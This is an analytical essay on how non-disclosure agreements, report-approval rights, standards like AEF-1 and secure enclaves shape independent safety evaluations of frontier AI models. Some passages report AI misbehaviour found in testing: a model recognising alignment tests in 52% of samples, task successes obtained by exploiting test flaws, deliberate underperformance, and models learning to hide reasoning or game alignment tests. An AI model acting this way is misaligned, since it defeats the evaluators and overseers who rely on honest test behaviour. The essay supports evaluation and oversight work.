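The tiers can also shift with the results. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the brief allows researchers to keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public would then learn least about the most dangerous models. This may be unavoidable in biology, but then it is more important that someone other than the developer can read the full results.

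Evaluators can often report a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing and reporting outside tests, reports that UK AISI found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across many harmful requests about hacking. It mentions that the testers built software to apply the pattern repeatedly, but it does not reveal the pattern.

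### A contract that fits each job

NDAs are also convenient, although OpenAI and the Forum don't emphasize this. They need no new law or technology, and companies already use confidentiality terms with potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and many others. Some alternatives are less mature. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Anthropic and UK AISI had taken part in tests of secure enclaves for evaluations, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

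The parties can also adapt a contract to the work. An evaluator that reviews the company's training experiments needs to know much more about the company than one that asks a nearly finished model a fixed set of questions. By default, OpenAI provides models and information intended for the public, and it provides more when a test requires it.

The claim that NDAs are quick is harder to support. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that negotiating a review takes up senior managers' time and that lawyers may need to supervise what reviewers see. When evaluators have three weeks or less with a model before its release, as they did with GPT-5.5, a slow negotiation could use up much of the testing time. A standard form would be quicker than a new contract for each engagement, so speed is a reason to agree on common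 terms in advance.

### What OpenAI has shared under NDA

The strongest evidence for the NDA is what evaluators have received after signing one. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI described three forms of assessment and wrote that outside assessors sign NDAs "to enable sharing of confidential, non-public information".

In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods to a question about the model. For GPT-5, the questions included whether it could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. OpenAI provided early snapshots of the model and some of its internal test results. Teams working on hacking and biology could test the model both with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal when it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

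A methodology review checks the developer's own work. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained the model further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat this experiment. OpenAI instead spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and records of the model's attempts, and asking for recommendations. It changed the experiment in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Outsiders could not have done this review using only public information.

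In the remaining form, expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and answer a structured survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model and asked them to devise their own scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, either money or free or subsidised use of its models, and some decline it. It says the compensation never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings.

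Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, described in the playbook, shows why the deeper access is worth having. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not hiding its abilities. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and found clear signs in 52% of these samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The figure was 0% in the comparison samples. The good behaviour was therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do when it did not suspect a test. OpenAI pointed this out itself, which counts in favour of its arrangements.

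### Whether checking drafts leads to more sharing

OpenAI says it reviews drafts to catch secrets and errors. This suggests a further argument for NDAs, which is that a developer can safely share more if it can check a report before publication.

The concern about errors is reasonable, because small choices by the evaluator can change a result greatly. Much depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. According to OpenAI, UK AISI improved performance on one hacking test by up to 59% when it let models process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 hours after finding that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. METR caught that problem itself, but a developer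 that knows its model well may notice others. A right to see the draft and comment on it, without a right to approve it, would be enough for the developer to point them out.

Evaluators can also check what a company writes about their work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators its summaries of their findings before release so they can confirm the facts. It keeps the final say over what appears in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model.

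A pilot by METR partly tests whether developers will share non-public information only if they can approve the resulting report. Companies provided such information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without receiving a right to approve the industry-level report. They did control whether METR could publish their non-public information, and any company could withdraw silently before giving that permission. So at least some developers will share secrets without a veto over the evaluator's conclusions, provided they can still protect those secrets. The pilot can't show whether they would have shared more with a veto, but it is still better evidence for the NDA than for the approval right.

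### Choosing evaluators and deciding what they report

In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes confidentiality agreements as one part of "security readiness", along with strict rules for handling data and controls on who can see it. The Forum says assessors should show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it. It also says developers should provide only the minimum information necessary and protect their weights and training data. Limiting what developers share is sensible because a leak does less harm if the evaluator never had the most valuable secrets.

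It is difficult to decide what information is necessary, because the evaluator may not know enough to ask for information the developer has. For example, an evaluator who has never heard of an internal test that went badly cannot explain why they need to know about it.

The Forum also leaves the choice of assessor, and the timing and depth of the work, largely to the developer. It reasonably points out that few organisations can do this work, that their methods vary in quality, and that systems for accrediting them are at an early stage. But a company that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one, and Brundage and colleagues note that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. The Forum presents its report as a description of current practices, not a set of standards.

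OpenAI's playbook adds guidance on what an evaluator should publish: the claim the test supports, what the tasks involved, the system tested, the time and computing power used, how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, and how it checked for misleading results. An evaluator could use this list in negotiations, since OpenAI would find it awkward to remove details that its own guidance asks for. However, the list is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The playbook does not explain who decides whether a concern is serious enough, and under the published contract excerpts, OpenAI usually decides.

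OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with its coding tool, Codex. This makes technical sense because many users will rely on Codex, and a poor harness can make a model look weaker than it is. The request also gives OpenAI more influence over the test.

### The comparison with financial audit and penetration testing

Confidentiality is normal in other kinds of outside checking. Financial auditors read a company's private accounts, and penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, learn where the defences fail. Few people think either profession lacks independence just because it keeps its clients' secrets.

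Penetration testing is a good comparison for much of the work on AI safeguards. When a tester finds a security flaw, everyone benefits if it stays secret until the company fixes it. Testers have published standards to follow, such as the US government's NIST SP 800-115. But a penetration test is mainly for the client, whereas the public has a direct interest in whether an AI model is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues also say that even in security work, findings should eventually become public so that the whole industry can improve.

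Financial audit is closer in this respect, because investors rely on the auditor's opinion without seeing the accounts behind it. But they have reasons to rely on it that readers of AI evaluations mostly lack. A financial auditor's duties to investors and the public come before its obligations to the client. If the client withholds evidence, professional standards set out how the auditor should reflect this in its opinion. The published OpenAI excerpts contain nothing comparable.

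In the United States, financial auditors of listed companies also answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can punish them. AI evaluators have no equivalent, although Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one.

Some standards are emerging. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, has published a best-practice document on evaluation. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Neither organisation has the PCAOB's power to discipline assessors for poor work.

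Demand for assessors may grow faster than these standards. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for the companies' internal controls to follow in January. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter requirements.

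Financial audits are still sometimes unreliable despite public oversight. The PCAOB's inspectors still find auditors who follow procedures without looking hard enough for deeper problems. Dependence on large clients is also a lasting weakness. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Some financial rules treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few leading developers.

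## The case for limiting what an NDA lets a company control

Financial auditors keep client information confidential but write their own opinions. Many people in AI evaluation want the same arrangement. They accept NDAs but object when a contract also lets the company decide what an evaluator may conclude. Brundage and colleagues even suggest a restrictive NDA for some sensitive information, which only part of the audit team would read, on the company's premises.

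The main organisation behind this view is the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. (The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, represents developers.) Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the association. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND among the other founding members. The association published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025, and Brundage and colleagues published their proposals a month later. At least four people co-wrote both documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

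### Secrets, facts and conclusions

A developer that reads a draft before publication may want to remove secrets, correct facts, or approve the conclusions. A contract can grant one of these powers without the others. Suppose an evaluator's draft contains this invented sentence:

> The model, which the developer trained on 40,000 simulated company networks, broke into our test network in 14 of 20 attempts, and we conclude that its safeguards are too weak for release.

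| Power | What the developer does | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Review for secrets | Removes the training detail because it would help competitors | "The model [detail removed] broke into our test network in 14 of 20 attempts, and we conclude that its safeguards are too weak for release." |
| Correction of facts | Sends logs showing that in two of the 14 successes the model reached only a decoy computer; the evaluator checks the logs and agrees | The original sentence, with "12 of 20" in place of "14 of 20" |
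| Approval of conclusions | Refuses permission to publish until the evaluator rewrites the ending | The original sentence, ending "and the developer is continuing to improve its safeguards" |

Readers lose little without the training detail, since they still learn that the evaluator considers the model unsafe. The correction makes the report more accurate, and the evaluator could have rejected it if the logs had not supported it. The rewritten ending hides the evaluator's judgement, even though it may be true. OpenAI's published approval right would allow all three changes. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but no undue influence over conclusions.

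In practice the powers overlap. A developer could argue that "14 of 20" is itself a secret because it tells competitors how capable the model is. If the evaluator had to remove it, the conclusion would appear without its evidence. Similarly, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Edits can be just as hard to classify. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Readers can't tell from that description whether Anthropic corrected facts or changed the emphasis.

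A contract can reduce the overlap by listing the only grounds on which a developer may remove something. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, contains such a list. It covers embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They ask companies to limit the scope of NDAs, leave evaluators full editorial control and let them publish their evidence as well as their findings. Companies could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

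The list does not include embarrassment, which makes it a clear improvement on an unlimited approval right. But it does include intellectual property, a category so broad that a developer could probably fit most technical findings into it. The signatories also want the redaction process to be "time-limited", but they do not explain whether the company must finish its review by a deadline or must eventually allow the removed passages to be published, both of which an evaluator would want.

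### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its first author, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, is a former acting director of CAISI, according to *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's notice for the association's launch event. AEF-1 is a standard with a checklist, not a model contract. The evaluator fills in the checklist for one evaluation and can include the answers in its report, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. A developer can still insist on bad terms, but a completed checklist shows readers which conditions the evaluation did not meet.

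*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions. AEF-1 requires at least open-ended queries, meaning evaluators can write their own prompts, and treats access to the model's internals as the ideal. This minimum is low because Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box testing apply to it, so an evaluation could meet the standard and still miss a dangerous ability. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to test thoroughly, though two honest evaluators could disagree about whether three weeks is enough.

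AEF-1 also requires the evaluator to control the scope of the evaluation, its methods and the presentation of its results. This condition is the most relevant to NDAs. A developer could remove a trade secret without violating it, but on a natural reading, an evaluation does not meet the condition if the developer can rewrite or block a conclusion.

Evaluators must also be open about their methods. The signatories of the September letter go further and want them to disclose what access they had and the broader terms of the evaluation. Evaluators cannot always do this on their own, because OpenAI's published confidentiality clause makes the terms of the agreement secret.

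To keep the evaluator independent, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over it. An ordinary fee would not obviously count as control. The letter says more specifically that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies and should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. OpenAI says it already keeps compensation separate from results, so this last rule would change little there.

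The letter names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are founding members of the association that wrote the standard, and none is a developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has endorsed key provisions. These endorsements are useful, but a standard for contracts needs support from both parties, so a developer's promise to offer AEF-1's conditions to every evaluator it invites would mean more.

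### Influence that a contract doesn't mention

Even an evaluator with full control over its report may soften it to please the developer. AEF-1 addresses this mainly through conflict-of-interest disclosures, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that its disclosure rules have many gaps. On the checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

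Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment of that company. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was too narrow to cover this conflict. But METR disclosed the job talks anyway, as AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts would require, and its list of disclosures is Bak-Coleman's source for them.

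AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding in them. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

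AEF-1 could easily copy rules from other fields. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Adding one question about the past four years to AEF-1 would close much of the employment gap. Two American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing product's maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

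Evaluators' hope of future access is harder to deal with. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access they depended on, had partial independence at most. These projects differ greatly from pre-release testing at a leading developer, but the same pressure exists there. A developer that can't veto a critical report can still decline to invite its author back. The September letter asks for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after unflattering findings, but it would still be difficult to prove that a developer had declined to renew an agreement in retaliation.

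### Standard terms and fuller reports

Brundage and colleagues propose replacing today's custom contracts with standardised terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors. If one evaluator insists on publishing its conclusions and another lets the company veto publication, a developer with something to hide will hire the second, and the first will lose work until it weakens its terms. If every contract contained the same publication clause, a developer couldn't get a weaker one by switching evaluators.

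Standard terms would not stop a developer from choosing an evaluator whose tests are easy to pass. To address this, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding, because safety claims now rest on tests run by developers or by vendors they select.

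Brundage and colleagues also want reports to follow a standard structure covering the audit's scope, reasoning and conclusions, and how much assurance those conclusions provide. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Without a stated level, readers might give a week of black-box testing the same weight as a long investigation of a company's records.

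Audit conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the developer has retrained the model. An evaluator would therefore need to be free to announce that a conclusion has lapsed, but a contract that requires approval for every disclosure lets the developer block that announcement.

To protect sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues would allow two versions of a report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full text, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. Directors could then compare the two and ask why managers had removed a passage. Unlike the published OpenAI excerpts, the proposal also gives evaluators a way to get a warning past the staff who arranged the test. However, a board may share management's interest in keeping bad news private, so the proposal's effectiveness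 depends heavily on which cases reach a regulator.

A contract should also specify what happens when the developer refuses access. An AI auditor could qualify its opinion or decline to give one, as a financial auditor can, or go further and reach an adverse conclusion when the company gives no good reason. For example, if a company says it never trained a model on the questions in a safety test, but won't let the auditor search the training data and won't explain why, the auditor could report that the company had failed to support its claim. This would discourage unexplained refusals without revealing any secrets. The auditor would need permission to mention the refusal, though, and should not penalise a company for withholding something like customers' private messages.

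The two-version approach assumes that the public can rely on an expert's judgement without seeing all the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this is possible yet for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because it learned to game them during training. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports Cotra's point. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

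Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Readers would then at least know what the evaluator had checked. But Cotra observes that companies do not usually structure their claims clearly enough for anyone to verify them. Until they do, removing evidence from a report does more damage than it would in a financial audit, where the methods are well established.

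### What evaluators should withhold

Evaluators who control their own reports also have to decide what to leave out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model version and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

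Small details on that list can matter a great deal. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a repeat of the test with similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87% might be no better. If the developer let the evaluator publish the 83% but not the number of questions, readers couldn't work this out.

ISED recommends withholding three kinds of material:

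- Test data with dangerous contents, such as questions and answers about making weapons. The evaluator should instead describe how it created and checked the data, perhaps with harmless synthetic examples.
- Methods of defeating a model's safeguards. The evaluator can send these securely to the developer or to a government institute, and give the public only a general description.
- A large part of any test set that developers might use for training. Even a partial release carries some risk, because a developer can generate similar questions from the published ones and train on those.

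The result resembles the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, but here the evaluator chooses what to withhold, and every item on the list protects either the public or the validity of the test. The list doesn't include the developer's commercial secrets, so an NDA would still have to cover those. But the NDA need not give the developer control over the dangerous material, since a responsible evaluator already has reasons to withhold it.

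### Whether developers would share less

The main objection is that inviting evaluators is mostly voluntary for developers. If the limits on NDAs are too strict, a developer can provide less information, choose a more accommodating evaluator or invite nobody. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. A report by someone who saw almost everything may be more useful, even when heavily redacted, than an unedited report by someone who saw very little.

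Supporters of limits can reply that they are not asking companies to publish secrets. The September letter lets a company redact intellectual property, and AEF-1 leaves room for this too, so the company would lose only its control over the conclusions. This reply is mostly right but understates the risk to the developer. An evaluator can get every fact right and still draw a foolish conclusion that might drive away customers, and a right to correct factual errors would not help the developer then. A right to publish a response alongside the report would be a better remedy than a veto.

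Events in late 2026 also favour the supporters. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's published principles for assessors ask for time to fix problems before publication, which would delay publication but not block it. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors and included protocols for resolving disputes and for publication. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce set out in advance what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. These companies were increasing access while evaluators asked for more freedom, which is the opposite of what we would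 expect if strict terms drove developers away.

However, this happened just after a series of alarming incidents with AI agents, when the companies' leaders had publicly called for embedded evaluators and signed a White House accord. Developers badly needed credible outsiders and may become less generous when the pressure eases. Anthropic's heavy redactions also suggest that a developer that doesn't change an evaluator's conclusions may still protect itself by removing evidence.

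Developers can also choose evaluators who have not adopted the AI Evaluator Forum's terms. Anthropic, for example, is working with the consulting firm Accenture, which was not one of the Forum's founders. The signatories of the September letter want conditions like theirs to be "standardized, codified, and enforced", but evaluators cannot enforce them alone.

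## The case for protections that do not rest on a promise

An evaluator under an NDA could still leak the developer's secrets, and a developer that hosts the test could still copy the questions. Some researchers would rather arrange the work so that neither side receives the other's secrets. One good reason to do this is that accidents happen even when everyone means to keep their promises. If a company's logging system saves an evaluator's questions and another team later trains a model on the logs, the test is ruined.

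In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 31 models that they say found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half. The study looked at well-known mathematics tests that anyone could download, so it is better evidence of how easily questions end up in training data than of developers breaking their word to evaluators. But a contract does little about careless leaks that nobody notices.

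### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define what each side wants and fears. Here, m stands for the developer (the paper's "model owner") and e for the evaluator.

- Iₘ and Iₑ are the sets of things that each side knows. They may overlap.
- Pₘ is the part of Iₘ that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator. The evaluator does not know any of it, so Pₘ ∩ Iₑ = ∅ (the two sets have nothing in common). Pₑ is the part of Iₑ that the evaluator wants to keep from the developer, so Pₑ ∩ Iₘ = ∅.
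- Rₑ is the part of Iₘ that the evaluator requires for the evaluation. Rₘ is the part of Iₑ that the developer requires.

A privacy problem exists if one side requires something that the other wants to keep private, which means that Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ or Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅. If both are true, the problem is mutual. (The paper's symbols are right, but the sentence that explains the first condition swaps the two parties.)

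Suppose a developer knows its model's weights and version number, and wants to hide only the weights. The evaluator asks for both, because it wants to search the weights for hidden abilities and to state which version it tested. The evaluator has a set of unpublished test questions and a written security policy, and wants to hide only the questions. The developer asks to read the policy. It also asks to watch what the evaluator types, to be sure that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, and this would reveal the questions. Then:

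- Pₘ ∩ Rₑ = {weights}
- Pₑ ∩ Rₘ = {test questions}

Neither set is empty, so the two sides have a mutual privacy problem.

An NDA deals with this by letting the parties share their secrets and penalizing misuse. The other approach is to reduce what each side requires. The evaluator needs to know how a model with those weights behaves, and to be sure that nobody has substituted a different model, but it doesn't need the weights themselves. Similarly, the developer can do without the questions if it has an assurance that the evaluator is doing what it agreed to do. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information, so an assurance can replace a secret in Rₑ or Rₘ. If the parties can make both replacements, both intersections are empty and neither side has to reveal anything it wanted to hide.

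Most earlier proposals gave this kind of protection only to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues describe one that required the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's code. Others used zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but assumed that the developer could see the whole audit.

In practice, evaluations also protected developers better than they protected evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to the evaluators' weak bargaining position, and add that a badly drafted legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and put the model's security at risk.

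### Site visits, managed laptops and divided teams

On-site review is the simplest way to let evaluators read confidential material without taking it away. The evaluator works in the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, and leaves without copies. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this the preferred format because it gives full control over access to the weights and training data.

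Tlaie and Farrell also thought compulsory inspections were not yet feasible. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments might regard foreign inspectors as spies. These are serious obstacles to compulsory inspections across borders, but much smaller ones to visits made at a company's invitation. Tlaie and Farrell recommended voluntary visits in the meantime, and METR's staff have since worked on OpenAI's premises.

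When evaluators work remotely, more can go wrong. Tlaie and Farrell's examples range from an evaluator who leaves a password in an unsecured file to a government that breaks into the evaluator's systems to steal the weights. An NDA gives evaluators a reason to be more careful, but it has no effect on a foreign intelligence service that is not a party to it.

Company-managed devices give a developer some of the control of a site visit when evaluators work remotely. The developer issues a laptop that blocks copying and records what the user does. Apollo Research wants outsiders to test checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and read large amounts of their raw chain of thought. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo would protect the developer by using machines the developer controls and limiting how fast data can leave them.

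A limit on connection speed that protects a model's weights is much too loose to protect the text the model produces. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy it, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. But the same connection can carry more than 10 gigabytes of text in a day, far more than any evaluator could read. A rival could learn a lot from that much chain of thought, perhaps enough to train its own model to reason in the same way.

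A clean team limits who sees a secret. When two competitors consider merging, a small group that takes no part in pricing or sales decisions studies both firms' figures and gives everyone else only general conclusions. In an AI evaluation, two of the evaluator's ten staff might read the developer's training records and tell their colleagues only whether the records support the company's claim. The developer could have a clean team too. A few of its engineers could see the hidden test and help the evaluator get the best performance out of the model, as long as they never spoke to the people who train it. That would partly address Anthropic's complaint about the secrecy of ARC's methods. A clean team still depends on promises, though fewer people have to keep them.

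The parties can also split an audit so that each person sees one part. One auditor reads the training data, another reads the model's reasoning, and a third examines computer security, so none of them learns the full training method. But some problems appear only when someone puts the parts together. Suppose a developer notices troubling reasoning at one checkpoint and responds by training the model on reasoning that looks better. The auditor of the training data sees a harmless set of examples, and the auditor of the reasoning sees an improvement. Only a person with both records would suspect that the developer had taught the model to hide its thinking. Apollo Research worries about repeated corrections of this kind, each reasonable in isolation.

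Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could read material too sensitive to show anyone outside the company, then give the auditors a summary or analysis. This could work well for counting or searching, where the auditors can check the model with planted examples. It is less convincing for questions of judgement, especially if the company trusts only its own model with its secrets.

Except for the developer's own clean team, these measures mainly protect the developer. Some leave the evaluator worse off, since a company that manages the laptop can read every question typed on it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and passes to each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but the developer must give up some control, and both sides must find an organisation they trust with all their secrets.

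### How a model and a hidden test can meet

In a standard computer science puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could both tell a trusted friend, or they could use a sealed computer running a program that both have read. The computer would take the two balances, output who is richer, delete everything and shut down. A secure enclave is an attempt to build such a computer. It is an isolated part of a computer that runs code on encrypted data and can prove to outsiders which code it is running.

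Trask and colleagues describe how to use one for an evaluation:

1. One side rents a computer with suitable chips and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything that the enclave holds in memory. Someone who owned the computer, and even took out the memory to inspect it, would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. The side that rented the machine can switch it off but has no other special power.
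2. The enclave proves what software it is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the fingerprints using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. It also sends a random number that must appear in the signed proof, so that nobody can pass off an old proof as a new one.
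3. Each side uploads its secrets over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends the test questions and its own code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever parties they chose beforehand.

A fingerprint is useful only if people know which program it identifies. The best solution is for the software's developers to publish source code that always builds into exactly the same program. Anyone can then build it, calculate the fingerprint and check that the two match. An evaluator without the skill to do this can ask somebody it trusts, and it takes only one honest person publishing a mismatch to expose a substitution.

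Step 4 is harder for an evaluator than for the millionaires, who can both read a program that compares two numbers, because a developer's code for running its model may be as secret as the weights. An evaluator that can't read that code needs another way to know that the code won't copy the questions and send them to the developer.

*Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out parts of its code, on the condition that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. A program checks the hidden code against the list and reports the result to the other side. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send the evaluator's questions out, even without knowing what the code does. This is a clever solution because a secret method for running a model usually consists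 of ordinary steps, and only their arrangement is secret.

An enclave still requires each side to trust that the chip's manufacturer has kept its signing keys safe and won't conspire with the company that owns the computer. Tlaie and Farrell also list side-channel attacks, in which a very capable attacker measures a machine's power use or timing and works out what it is calculating.

The other technical options are less ready. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting it, so the parties would not have to trust a chip. But Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from usable with modern language models. In March 2025 they considered enclaves the most promising option, though they noted that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, 2025) similarly proposed running AI safety benchmarks in trusted execution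 environments (another name for enclaves). Tinfoil (2026), which sells such technology, calls its version a "verifiable clean room".

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

The first trial to bring together a developer and a government evaluator protected no real secrets. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, which develops the privacy software PySyft, ran it with Anthropic and UK AISI. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The computation took just over a minute. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would not accept for a commercial model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the trial gave useful feedback on the features PySyft still needed before anyone could trust it with confidential material.

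Google DeepMind took that next step in a pilot that it announced on 27 August 2026. It supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret, and two organisations tested it separately:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.
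- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Both ran their tests with PySyft in an enclave on Google's cloud. For the AVERI test, the enclave used a processor with Intel's memory encryption and one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip. The table shows who could see what in that test.

| | Google DeepMind | AVERI |
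|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Only part of it |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| The model's answers | No | Yes |
| Findings | A confidential report from AVERI | Yes |

AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. According to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's pilot report, the confidential report to Google contained written findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method can work but learned nothing about the model's safety.

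The resources required are also hard to judge. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, but they took that figure from NVIDIA's measurements of its own chip and did not measure it in the pilot. They don't give a cost in money. They say the main burden was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies, although it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

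Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. The technical report is more careful. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so it is to their credit that it admits three weaknesses:

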